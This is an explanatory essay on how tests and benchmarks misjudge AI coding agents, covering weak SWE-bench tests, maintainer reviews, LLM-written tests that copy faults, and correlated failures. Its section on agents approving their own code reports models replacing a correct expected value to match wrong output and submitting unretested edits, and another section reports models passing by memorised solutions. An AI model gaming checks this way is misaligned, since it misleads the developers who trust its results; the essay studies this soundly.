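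A score measures how often an agent's patches pass tests that a developer wrote to accompany one particular solution, though people usually read it as the share of real issues the agent can resolve. The tests only had to check a change whose author already knew how it worked, not a solution written by someone else.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve through points with x and y coordinates, and the issue required it to handle missing values. The benchmark's test used data with gaps in both x and y. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then have different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it stops with an error if only x has a gap. If x is missing in one row and y in another, the columns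 will have equal lengths, and the function might pair x values with the wrong y values without any warning.

To find more cases, Yu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on the human solutions and on patches that had already passed the original tests. When a patch and the human solution behaved differently, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were insufficient. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of the patches were wrong.

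After Yu and colleagues added the new tests and repaired an error in how the harness read its logs, the leading agents' scores fell by roughly one or two percentage points, and 11 of the 45 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed. The top two agents, Amazon's at 55.0% and devlo at 54.2%, were now tied at 53.6%. The correction matters a lot to someone choosing between those two, though it hardly changes the answer to whether agents can pass about half of the tasks. The 36 tasks are a minimum, since the method works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed and finds only the faults that the extra tests trigger.

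### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A company that looks at SWE-bench scores often wants to know how much work an agent would save its developers. To save them work, a patch has to be good enough to merge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared that standard with passing automated tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then reviewed 15 patches by hand, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. These four still had some value, since the researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, while the original developers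 had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger and more careful study. Four active maintainers from three of SWE-bench's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which their projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore expressed every result as a share of this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

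The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or because they broke other code, and others only because of their style or quality. We therefore can't conclude that half of the passes left the issue unresolved. Complaints about style are relevant to whether a patch saves a maintainer's time, but not to whether it resolves the issue.

The study also differed from normal use in that each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the 24-point figure can't be applied to current models, but it does show that a benchmark's tests can apply very different standards from the people who wrote them.

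### Why OpenAI dropped two benchmarks

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

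In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had requested. The description of one task from sympy, a mathematics library, covers one issue, but its tests cover three.

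The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it selected because a model kept failing them. About 82 of those were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the other 362 may contain more. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's selection also favoured one kind of error, because an audit of tasks that a model often fails will mostly find tests that are too strict and miss those that are too easy to pass.

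GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible because their tests were unfair. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. When a model passes because it remembers the solution, the pass is not evidence for the claim being tested, and remembering helps most where the tests are unfair to other models. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly measured exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them.

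OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

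### Audits of patches that had already passed

Yao and colleagues, who reported the shortened gzip data, looked for the opposite error. They collected 4,487 attempts by recent models that had passed one of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent divided the task's instructions into separate requirements and wrote tests for any that the attempt seemed to violate. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second agent then checked, using only the instructions, that the test added no requirements. In the table, "refuted" means that an attempt failed such a test.

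| Benchmark | Origin of its tests | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Pull requests | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Original code changes, reviewed by people | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
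| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The two highest rates come from benchmarks whose designers wrote new tests to avoid weak ones. The rates are probably higher because the tasks are longer and contain more requirements for a test to miss. However, the SWE-Marathon rate is based on only 28 attempts at two tasks.

These rates may depend considerably on how one reads the instructions. Yao and colleagues also tried a method that takes less work, reusing each new test on every other attempt at the same task. It refuted 1,863 attempts on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit had refuted only 49% of those. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions.

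Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, compared 33 studies of this kind and declined to combine their error rates because the studies counted different things. One study may report the share of passing patches that are wrong, another the share of tasks, and a third may examine only patches that already looked suspicious. They instead described what each kind of evidence can show. A test that fails before a repair and passes after it shows that the patch handles that example. Passing regression tests show that the patch preserved the older behaviour they check. A comparison with a reference program can reveal a difference, but someone still has to decide whether the requirements allow it.

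It is often hard to decide whether a patch that differs from the developers' own is wrong. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of the 177 patches judged correct had different code from the developers' patches, and some changed a different part of the program. Yao and colleagues cite another study in which reviewers could confirm a fault in only 28.6% of the patches that behaved differently from the reference.

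### Correct work that fails, and the case for narrow tests

Graders for agents that operate a computer through its screen have similar trouble with valid alternatives. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examines 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed all of them, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed.

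Dong and colleagues found that 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in seven the task was broken. One broken task required the agent to display the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from 21.7% on two of the benchmarks to zero on WorkArena, but the sample included only 24 WorkArena attempts, so the true share there could be as high as 12%. The researchers sampled only failures, so their audit can't be used to estimate how many passes were wrong.

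METR's maintainers found less of this on SWE-bench. They reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found valid work on only one of those tasks. This can be consistent with OpenAI's figure of 59.4%, which counts tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, among tasks selected because a model often failed them. An agent can still submit a wrong solution to a task with an unfair test, and METR counted only tasks where the tests had rejected a correct one.

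Wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out in a score. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and the tests reject 50 of these and accept 50 of the wrong ones. The score is 50%, which is right, although 100 verdicts are wrong. Auditing only the passes would lower the score to 45% and make it less accurate. The corrected rates from Yao and colleagues have this limitation, since their audit could remove passes but not add them.

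Narrow tests also have advantages. METR notes that anyone can reuse them on a new system, and that they run quickly and need no human reviewer. They are also more consistent than people if METR's maintainers are typical, since those maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Judging each result on its merits is expensive even when a machine does it. The savings that Yao and colleagues report for their cheaper method imply that the full audit of 2,931 passes on three benchmarks cost about $26,000, or $9 per pass.

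A team can combine the two by running the narrow tests on everything and having people review a random sample of both the passes and the failures. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks, and reviewers find that 40 of 50 sampled passes and 5 of 50 sampled failures are correct. The estimated share of correct work is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%, give or take about 7 points. The reviewers have to judge the work against the claim from the first step, because if they only apply the tests' criteria, they will repeat the tests' mistakes.

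## Take the expected answers from somewhere other than the code

The shop's Test C passes because its author copied the expected fee from the faulty program. The same thing can happen on a much larger scale when a language model reads a program to write tests for it, because the program is then the model's main evidence of the right answers.

### Six sources of expected answers

Barr and colleagues divide test oracles into those someone has specified, those a tester derives from other material, implicit ones such as "the program must not crash", and people. The table splits derived oracles into three common kinds and applies each source to the shop.

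| Source | In the shop | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule that orders of 50 euros or more ship free | Mistakes in the rule, and behaviour that the rule leaves out |
| Reference program | A spreadsheet in which the accountants calculate the same fees | Mistakes that both programs contain |
| Earlier version or stored snapshot | Last month's fees for the same orders | Faults that were already there, and anything in new features |
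| Metamorphic relation | Adding an item never raises the fee | Wrong answers that still satisfy the relation |
| Implicit check | The function doesn't crash | Every wrong fee that the function returns normally |
| Human judgement | The manager looks through the fees | Whatever the manager overlooks or doesn't know |

Few teams have a specification written in mathematical logic, so most testers rely on ordinary documents, which leave questions open. For example, the shop's rule doesn't specify whether a 55-euro order with a 10-euro voucher counts as 55 euros or 45. A tester who notices this gap should ask the manager, because looking in the code for the answer would make the code the oracle.

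A reference program is useful when nobody can work out the answers by hand, as with many scientific programs. The tester runs it and the program under test on the same inputs and investigates any difference. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because programs written separately from the same specification can contain the same mistake.

A metamorphic relation is a known link between a program's outputs for related inputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes e^x. A tester can check that e^0.3 × e^−0.3 = 1 without knowing the value of e^0.3. If the program approximates e^x by 1 + x + x²/2, it returns 1.345 for 0.3 and 0.745 for −0.3. Their product is 1.002, so the check fails if its tolerance is tighter than 0.002. But a program that computes 2^x by mistake passes on every input, because 2^a × 2^−a is also 1, and so does a program that always returns 1. Checking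 one known value, such as e^1 ≈ 2.718, would catch both. The relation in the table has a similar weakness, because the shop's faulty function drops the fee slightly too late but never raises it for a larger order.

These relations don't have to be numerical. For example, a search for pages that contain either of two words should find at least as many pages as a search for just one of them. The hard part is finding suitable relations. According to Barr and colleagues, testers usually inspect the program and work them out by hand, so the expected answers may end up coming from the code again.

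Implicit checks need no knowledge of the task, so a tester can run them on millions of inputs with little effort, but they would miss the fault in the shop's function because it never crashes. People can notice mistakes that no document mentions, but they are slow and make mistakes too. Some tools run a program many times and list the rules that held in every run, and someone then has to separate the real rules from the accidental ones. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules. Such a tool might report that the shop's fee is 5 euros for every total up to and including 50, which looks plausible to anyone who doesn't remember the exact rule.

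### How tests come to copy the code

Test generators took their expected answers from the code long before language models. Charoosaei and colleagues explain that older tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop assert the program's current behaviour and so assume that the code is correct.

A language model that writes tests can copy a fault from the code into the expected answer without running the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a Java method that compares the contents of two pieces of text. The method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if the program stores the two in different types of object. The faulty version returns false in that case, and a model given that version wrote a test that expected false.

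Many tools then add a filter that makes the problem worse. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) examines two tools that try to increase the share of code that the tests execute. CoverAgent discards every test that fails on the current code and discourages the model from writing similar ones. CoverUp shows the model the failure and asks it to repair the test. Neither tool tries to find out whether the test is wrong or has found a bug.

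Mathews and Nagappan ran the tools on 287 faulty programs that students had written. CoverAgent rejected 470 tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one, and CoverUp rejected 400. CoverAgent's final suites were fault-enforcing for 171 programs. CoverUp produced suites for only 91 programs, and 62 of those were fault-enforcing. GitHub Copilot, which neither ran nor filtered its tests, produced a fault-revealing suite for 194 programs and a fault-enforcing one for 12. They also tried CoverAgent and CoverUp on an old version of the SymPy library that had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1, a fault that lasted more than three years. Both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

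### What snapshot tests are good for

Tests that take their expected answers from the code can still be useful for showing when its behaviour changes. Developers call them regression tests, or snapshot tests if a tool stores the whole output in a file and compares later outputs with it.

Suppose the shop's team rewrites the fee function to make it faster. The team can store the old function's fee for each of the 20,000 possible totals and compare the new function's fees with them. Any difference shows that the rewrite has changed the function's behaviour. The team doesn't need a specification for this, but as Barr and colleagues point out, the method relies on the previous version being right. A new function that reproduces the fault at 50 euros will pass.

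The stored fees also help when someone corrects the fault. Only one of the 20,000 fees changes, from 5 to 0, and a reviewer can compare that change with the rule. A programmer is less likely to undo the correction if the failing test has a name such as `test_fee_same_as_last_release` instead of `test_fee_is_correct`. When the shop changes the rule, the team has to replace the stored fees, and a new feature has no old answers to compare with.

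### Experiments with faulty code

Several researchers have measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model then writes. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for three collections of Python tasks. For each task they kept at most one faulty program, choosing the one that failed the fewest of the task's own tests. The same model then wrote tests in the conversation that contained the faulty program, as an assistant would if a programmer asked for code and then for tests. It also wrote tests in a new conversation that contained only the task description. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was in the conversation and 25% when it wasn't.

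In a related experiment, a model given only the description had a fault detection rate 13.2 percentage points higher than one given both the description and the code. Adding the description to a prompt that already contained the code raised detection by only 1.9 points. Konstantinou and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to check their tests with a series of questions. But with the code still in the prompt, detection remained 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone.

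The tests written from the description probably detected more faults because their expected answers were right more often. They were not more thorough, since average line coverage was about 97% either way and they often triggered fewer faults than the others. When the researchers used deliberately vague descriptions for one of the collections, detection was still more than 10 points higher than with the code in view.

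The tasks in that study were short, and models had written the faults. Zhao and colleagues used real bugs in 318 methods from 17 Java projects. Eleven models wrote tests from the faulty version of each method and also from the corrected version, and the researchers ran all the tests on both versions. Of the tests written from faulty code, 3.84% were fault-enforcing and 2.98% were fault-revealing. For tests written from corrected code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. A team looking for an unknown bug doesn't have the corrected code, so a study that gives models only correct programs will overstate how many bugs the models' tests would find.

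Models that wrote a larger share of fault-revealing tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of fault-enforcing tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.72. This may be because a model that follows code more accurately also reproduces its faults more accurately.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect on the probabilities that a model assigns to a test. A model reads and writes text in fragments called tokens. If *T* is a test with tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and *C* is the code that comes before it, the score is the average log probability of a token:

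S(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σ log P(*tᵢ* | *C*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

With DeepSeek-V3, one of three models used to calculate these scores, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 per token after the faulty code and −1.31 after the corrected code. For a test of 100 tokens, that difference of 0.10 per token makes the test e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable after the faulty code. Fault-revealing tests had higher average scores after the corrected code.

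Charoosaei and colleagues studied the effects of adding generated tests to large projects. They planted small faults in the code around each change in 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose when it was also given the correct version. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for the changed lines of each faulty version, with up to six turns to make the test pass.

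Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests were fault-enforcing and 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. Most of the others were weak. In practice, the usual tools would discard even the fault-revealing tests, because they discard any test that keeps failing. The researchers kept these tests only to count them. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should raise one.

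Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and a test that enforced it, through the projects' later pull requests for up to 14 months. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced the fault. Nearly all the rest left the study because developers had rewritten the code being tested, and only seven began to reveal the fault. The developers' own tests later caught the fault in 36% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6% of the Qiskit cases and 8% of the pandas cases.

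The percentages apply only to pull requests with a fault that the existing tests miss. If the code is right, a test that takes its expected answers from the code is right too, so a smaller share of the tests in a real suite will enforce a fault. The figures also come from a single model and vary widely between pull requests. The 95% confidence interval for SciPy's 16.9% runs from 8% to 26%.

### How agents approve their own wrong code

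A coding agent often writes a program, tests it and decides when it is finished. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied how this goes wrong on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, in which engineers divide a structure into many small pieces to calculate how it bends or vibrates. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent harnesses, where they could run and revise their code. In 249 of the 1,020 runs, the model submitted a program that failed the researchers' checks.

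Three language models read the record of each of these runs and labelled the weaknesses in the agent's testing. A fourth model settled the 145 cases where their labels differed. A run could have several labels.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Important cases left untested | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a cube aligned with the axes, and its program failed on a distorted shape |
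| Only general consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a program because a matrix was symmetric and a few other general properties held |
| Program and tests share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in the same way in both |
| Test changed to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a strain calculation after its tests had passed, and submitted it without another run |
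| Assertions too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

The two most common weaknesses are those of the shop's Tests B and A, and more than half of the runs had both. In 28.5% of the runs, the expected answer had the same error as the program, as in Test C. An agent creates the same weakness when it changes a correct test to fit its program. Independent expected answers would therefore help with a substantial minority of these failures, but most of the runs also needed better inputs or stricter checks.

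Hamdi and colleagues labelled only the runs that ended in wrong code, so the figures don't show how often agents tested just as poorly and still wrote correct code. The judges also had the correct program and the results of the researchers' checks, which make a gap in the tests much easier to spot.

### Write the tests before the code

The simplest remedy is to write down the expected answers before the program exists, or at least before looking at it. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, this raised the share of faults detected from 14% to 25%. Most faults still went undetected, but the researchers had deliberately chosen hard ones.

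Tests that a model writes from a description are also often wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh et al., 2026) measured how many of these tests pass on a correct program, and found that 35% to 70% did, depending on the model and benchmark. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, 28 required something that the description didn't specify. For example, a test might require a function to sort the original list when the description specifies only that it return a sorted list. Another 12 were invalid because the description was ambiguous or incomplete.

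Taherkhani and colleagues propose a way to filter out invalid tests without a correct program. The model first writes only the inputs for each test. It then completes the test several times, and the method keeps the most frequent version. This raised the share of valid tests to between 51% and 77%. Next, the model writes several candidate programs, and the method runs every test on every program. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group a score:

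score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

Four programs that all pass the same ten tests score 20, and nine programs that all pass the same eight tests score 24, so the method chooses the nine. It then keeps only the tests that those nine programs pass. Between 84% and 91% of the tests it kept were valid, and it discarded no more than 11% of the valid ones.

This is a large improvement, but it again uses code as the oracle. If most of the candidate programs contain the same mistake, the method will discard the test that reveals it and keep any test that expects the wrong answer.

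### Hide the code from the tester

If the program already exists, a team can still hide its code from the tester. Zhao and colleagues had a model read a faulty method and describe what it was supposed to do. The model then wrote tests from this description, without the code. In a stronger version, the model had to look for mistakes and omissions in the code before writing the description. The table shows the average number of methods, out of 318, for which a model wrote at least one test of each kind.

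| What the model had when writing tests | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 62 | 45 |
| Code and a description | 61 | 52 |
| Code and an instruction to look for mistakes first | 66 | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 29 | 55 |
| Description only | 48 | 73 |
| Description only, written after looking for mistakes | 42 | 87 |

Neither the description nor the instruction to look for mistakes helped much while the model still had the code. With neither the code nor a description, the model had to guess, and only 57% of its tests passed on either version of the method, compared with 81% when it had a description.

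Even the best approach missed the bug in 231 of the 318 methods. One reason is that a description can repeat the fault in the code. Two people read all the descriptions that two of the models had written with the stronger version, and found the original fault in 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's. Tests often missed the bug even when the description was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the correct behaviour of 198 methods, but its tests detected the bug in only 80 of them. The tests for the other 118 must have used inputs that didn't trigger the bug, or made some other mistake. The bugs also come from a well-known public collection, so the models may have seen some of the corrections in training, which would make the descriptions better than a team could expect for new code.

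People can write the requirements instead. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) wrote a requirement in ordinary business language for each of ten real bugs in a Java library. Five models then turned each requirement into a small program that computes the expected answers. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' hand-built oracle on 89% of the test cases on average, and the weakest agreed on 66%. Every model did badly on one bug, where the right number type depends on how many decimal digits the input has.

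This was a small pilot study, and Ma and Eisty wrote the requirements after reading the corrections. Someone who wrote a requirement before the bug was known might not have mentioned the behaviour that mattered. The study also measured agreement with the intended answers, not the share of bugs the tests would catch.

### Use a separate tester

Barr and colleagues trace the idea of separating the tester from the programmer back to Alan Turing. Hamdi and colleagues tried it with two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, one of which wrote the program while the other tested it. The tester had the task description and a compiled copy of the program, so it could run the program but not see the source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent comments to the coder, and only it could approve the final version.

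With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 75 when the roles were reversed. The chance that three attempts at the same task all succeed is more useful to engineers who rely on such a system repeatedly. It was 88.8% in the first arrangement and 84.7% in the second. When each model worked alone and had to write the program in one go, without running it, the chance was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable.

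Part of the gain probably came from running and revising the code, not from the separate tester. Claude Opus 5's figure rose from 65.9% to 77.1% when it could run code, without a separate tester. The study did not try Astra or Fable this way. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same tools and budget as the pair.

In one run, a second agent did help. Fable's first program matched a known exact solution with an error of about 10^−11, but Astra tried other loads and shapes and found failures. After a partial correction, Astra moved the whole boundary of the object by the same amount and found that a point inside had moved by a different amount. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected it. Astra's test was a general consistency check, the kind that many of the failed agents had relied on. Such checks are worth running alongside other kinds.

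A strong programmer isn't necessarily a strong tester. In separate single-attempt trials, Fable scored highest for writing programs, at 87.1%. But on average only 49.9% of the tests it wrote accepted the correct program and rejected all the planted wrong ones, compared with 82.6% for Astra. The pair with Fable as tester still did slightly better, but the difference was four submissions in 85, which could easily be chance.

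Sixteen of the 170 submissions from the two pairs were wrong, and the tester had approved all sixteen after they passed all its tests.

### When a test and the code disagree

Tests with independent expected answers will sometimes fail on correct code because the test is wrong. Automatic tools usually assume the code is right when the two disagree, so a team that wants to keep the tests that reveal faults needs someone to read the failing tests and decide whether the test or the code is wrong.

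Two studies suggest that a reviewer would have to read five to nine failing tests to find one that reveals a fault. In the three projects that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, 11% to 14% of the tests that still failed after six turns revealed the planted fault, and the rest were invalid. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, about 15% of the tests that failed on the faulty code revealed the bug when the model had written them from that code, and about 22% did with the best descriptions. Every program in these studies had a fault, so a reviewer would have to read more failing tests per fault in a project where most of the code is correct.

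The review goes faster if each expected answer comes with its source, such as a sentence from the requirements or a short calculation. For an order of 50 euros, a tester could write "orders of 50 euros or more ship free" next to the expected fee of 0. A reviewer can check that without opening the code. For Test C, the only source to write down would have been the program's own output of 5.

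## Find out if a second check shares the first one's mistake

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and soon found that the telescope could not focus properly. Its main mirror, 2.4 metres across, was too flat towards its edge, and the error was ten times the permitted size. *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990) describes how the mirror passed its tests.

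The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, polished the mirror in cycles. Workers reflected light off the surface, compared the result with what a correct mirror should produce, and polished away the difference. They used a reflective null corrector for the comparison. This instrument was made of two small mirrors and a lens, and the lens was 1.3 mm out of place. The workers had set its position with a measuring rod, but their equipment had focused on a cap on the rod instead of the rod itself. Every round of polishing therefore brought the mirror closer to the wrong shape. Perkin-Elmer then certified the finished mirror with the same instrument.

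Two other instruments had shown the error years before the launch. One imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror and showed that the null corrector was wrong. The other, a second null corrector made only of lenses, showed that the mirror was wrong. Both times, the people who saw the results blamed the instrument that produced them. Nobody had checked the dimensions of the first null corrector since its assembly.

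The certification was almost worthless because it used the same reference as the polishing. The other two measurements were useful, but people explained them away. Even an instrument several times too crude to certify the mirror could have revealed an error ten times the tolerance. A team that adds a second tester, program or AI judge can likewise choose one that shares the first one's error, or dismiss an independent one that disagrees.

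### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Two programs written for the same task usually don't fail independently, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other. If each program fails on 0.5% of inputs, it is therefore usually wrong to multiply the two rates and conclude that both fail together on only 0.0025% of inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a model that shows why.

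Imagine all the versions of a program that programmers might write, and let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Multiplying the failure rates gives the first term, E[θ]². Since a variance is never negative, the true figure is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

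For example, suppose half of all programmers mishandle a boundary case that makes up 1% of inputs, and nobody makes any other mistake. Then θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. Each version fails on 0.5% of inputs on average, but two versions fail together on 0.5² × 1%, or 0.25%, which is a hundred times the 0.0025% you would get by multiplying their failure rates. If the first version fails on an input, the second has a 50% chance of failing on it too.

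A majority vote among three versions would not help here. The vote is wrong on an input if at least two versions fail, which has probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is 0.5 when θ is 0.5, the same as for a single version. If 10% of programmers made the mistake, the vote would be wrong on 2.8% of the boundary cases. If 70% made it, the vote would be wrong on 78% of them, compared with 70% for a single version.

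### Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a repetition with coding agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether independently written programs fail independently. People at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers ran a million tests on the versions. The individual versions were very reliable, but several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

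In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models, run in five agent harnesses, with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. When those 48 versions were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed. The other 21 shared many of their failures. At least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the versions had failed independently.

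Using a different agent or language often didn't prevent shared mistakes. In 87 of 158 pairs of failing versions from different agent harnesses, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common shared fault was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The requirement is clear enough, but many agents made the obvious calculation and found the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

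Ambiguity in the specification caused a smaller group of failures. Two conditions compare an angle with a limit, and the specification leaves open which of two mathematically equivalent angles to use. The program's comparison routine treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the choice can change the answer when the angle is very close to the limit. When a version used a different angle from the researchers' reference program, the resulting differences counted as failures.

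Voting still reduced failures considerably. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three versions, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad version, whose 10,469 failures add 218 to the single-version average. Voting couldn't correct for a fault that two versions in a group shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

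Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. A vote among five of the remaining programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the prompt made little difference. The best pairing of models was correct 97% of the time, slightly less than the 98% its stronger model reached alone.

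The two studies are consistent if voting mainly protects against choosing a poor program. A team that already knows which model is best may gain little from voting.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used only totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two programs can therefore fail on different tests and still share a mistake.

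### Comparing programs without knowing the right answer

Differential testing means running two or more programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right output, because if two programs disagree and only one answer can be right, at least one program is wrong.

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on a model's error rate based on how often its programs disagree. Suppose a model writes two programs for the same task, and each has probability *e* of giving a wrong output on a random input. The programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the probability of disagreement is at most 2*e*. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, the error rate must be at least 5%.

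Programs that always agree can all be wrong, so the bound does not work in the other direction. Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two collections of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, and ran them on about a thousand inputs per task. The programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on average in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Agreement was therefore fairly weak evidence of correctness.

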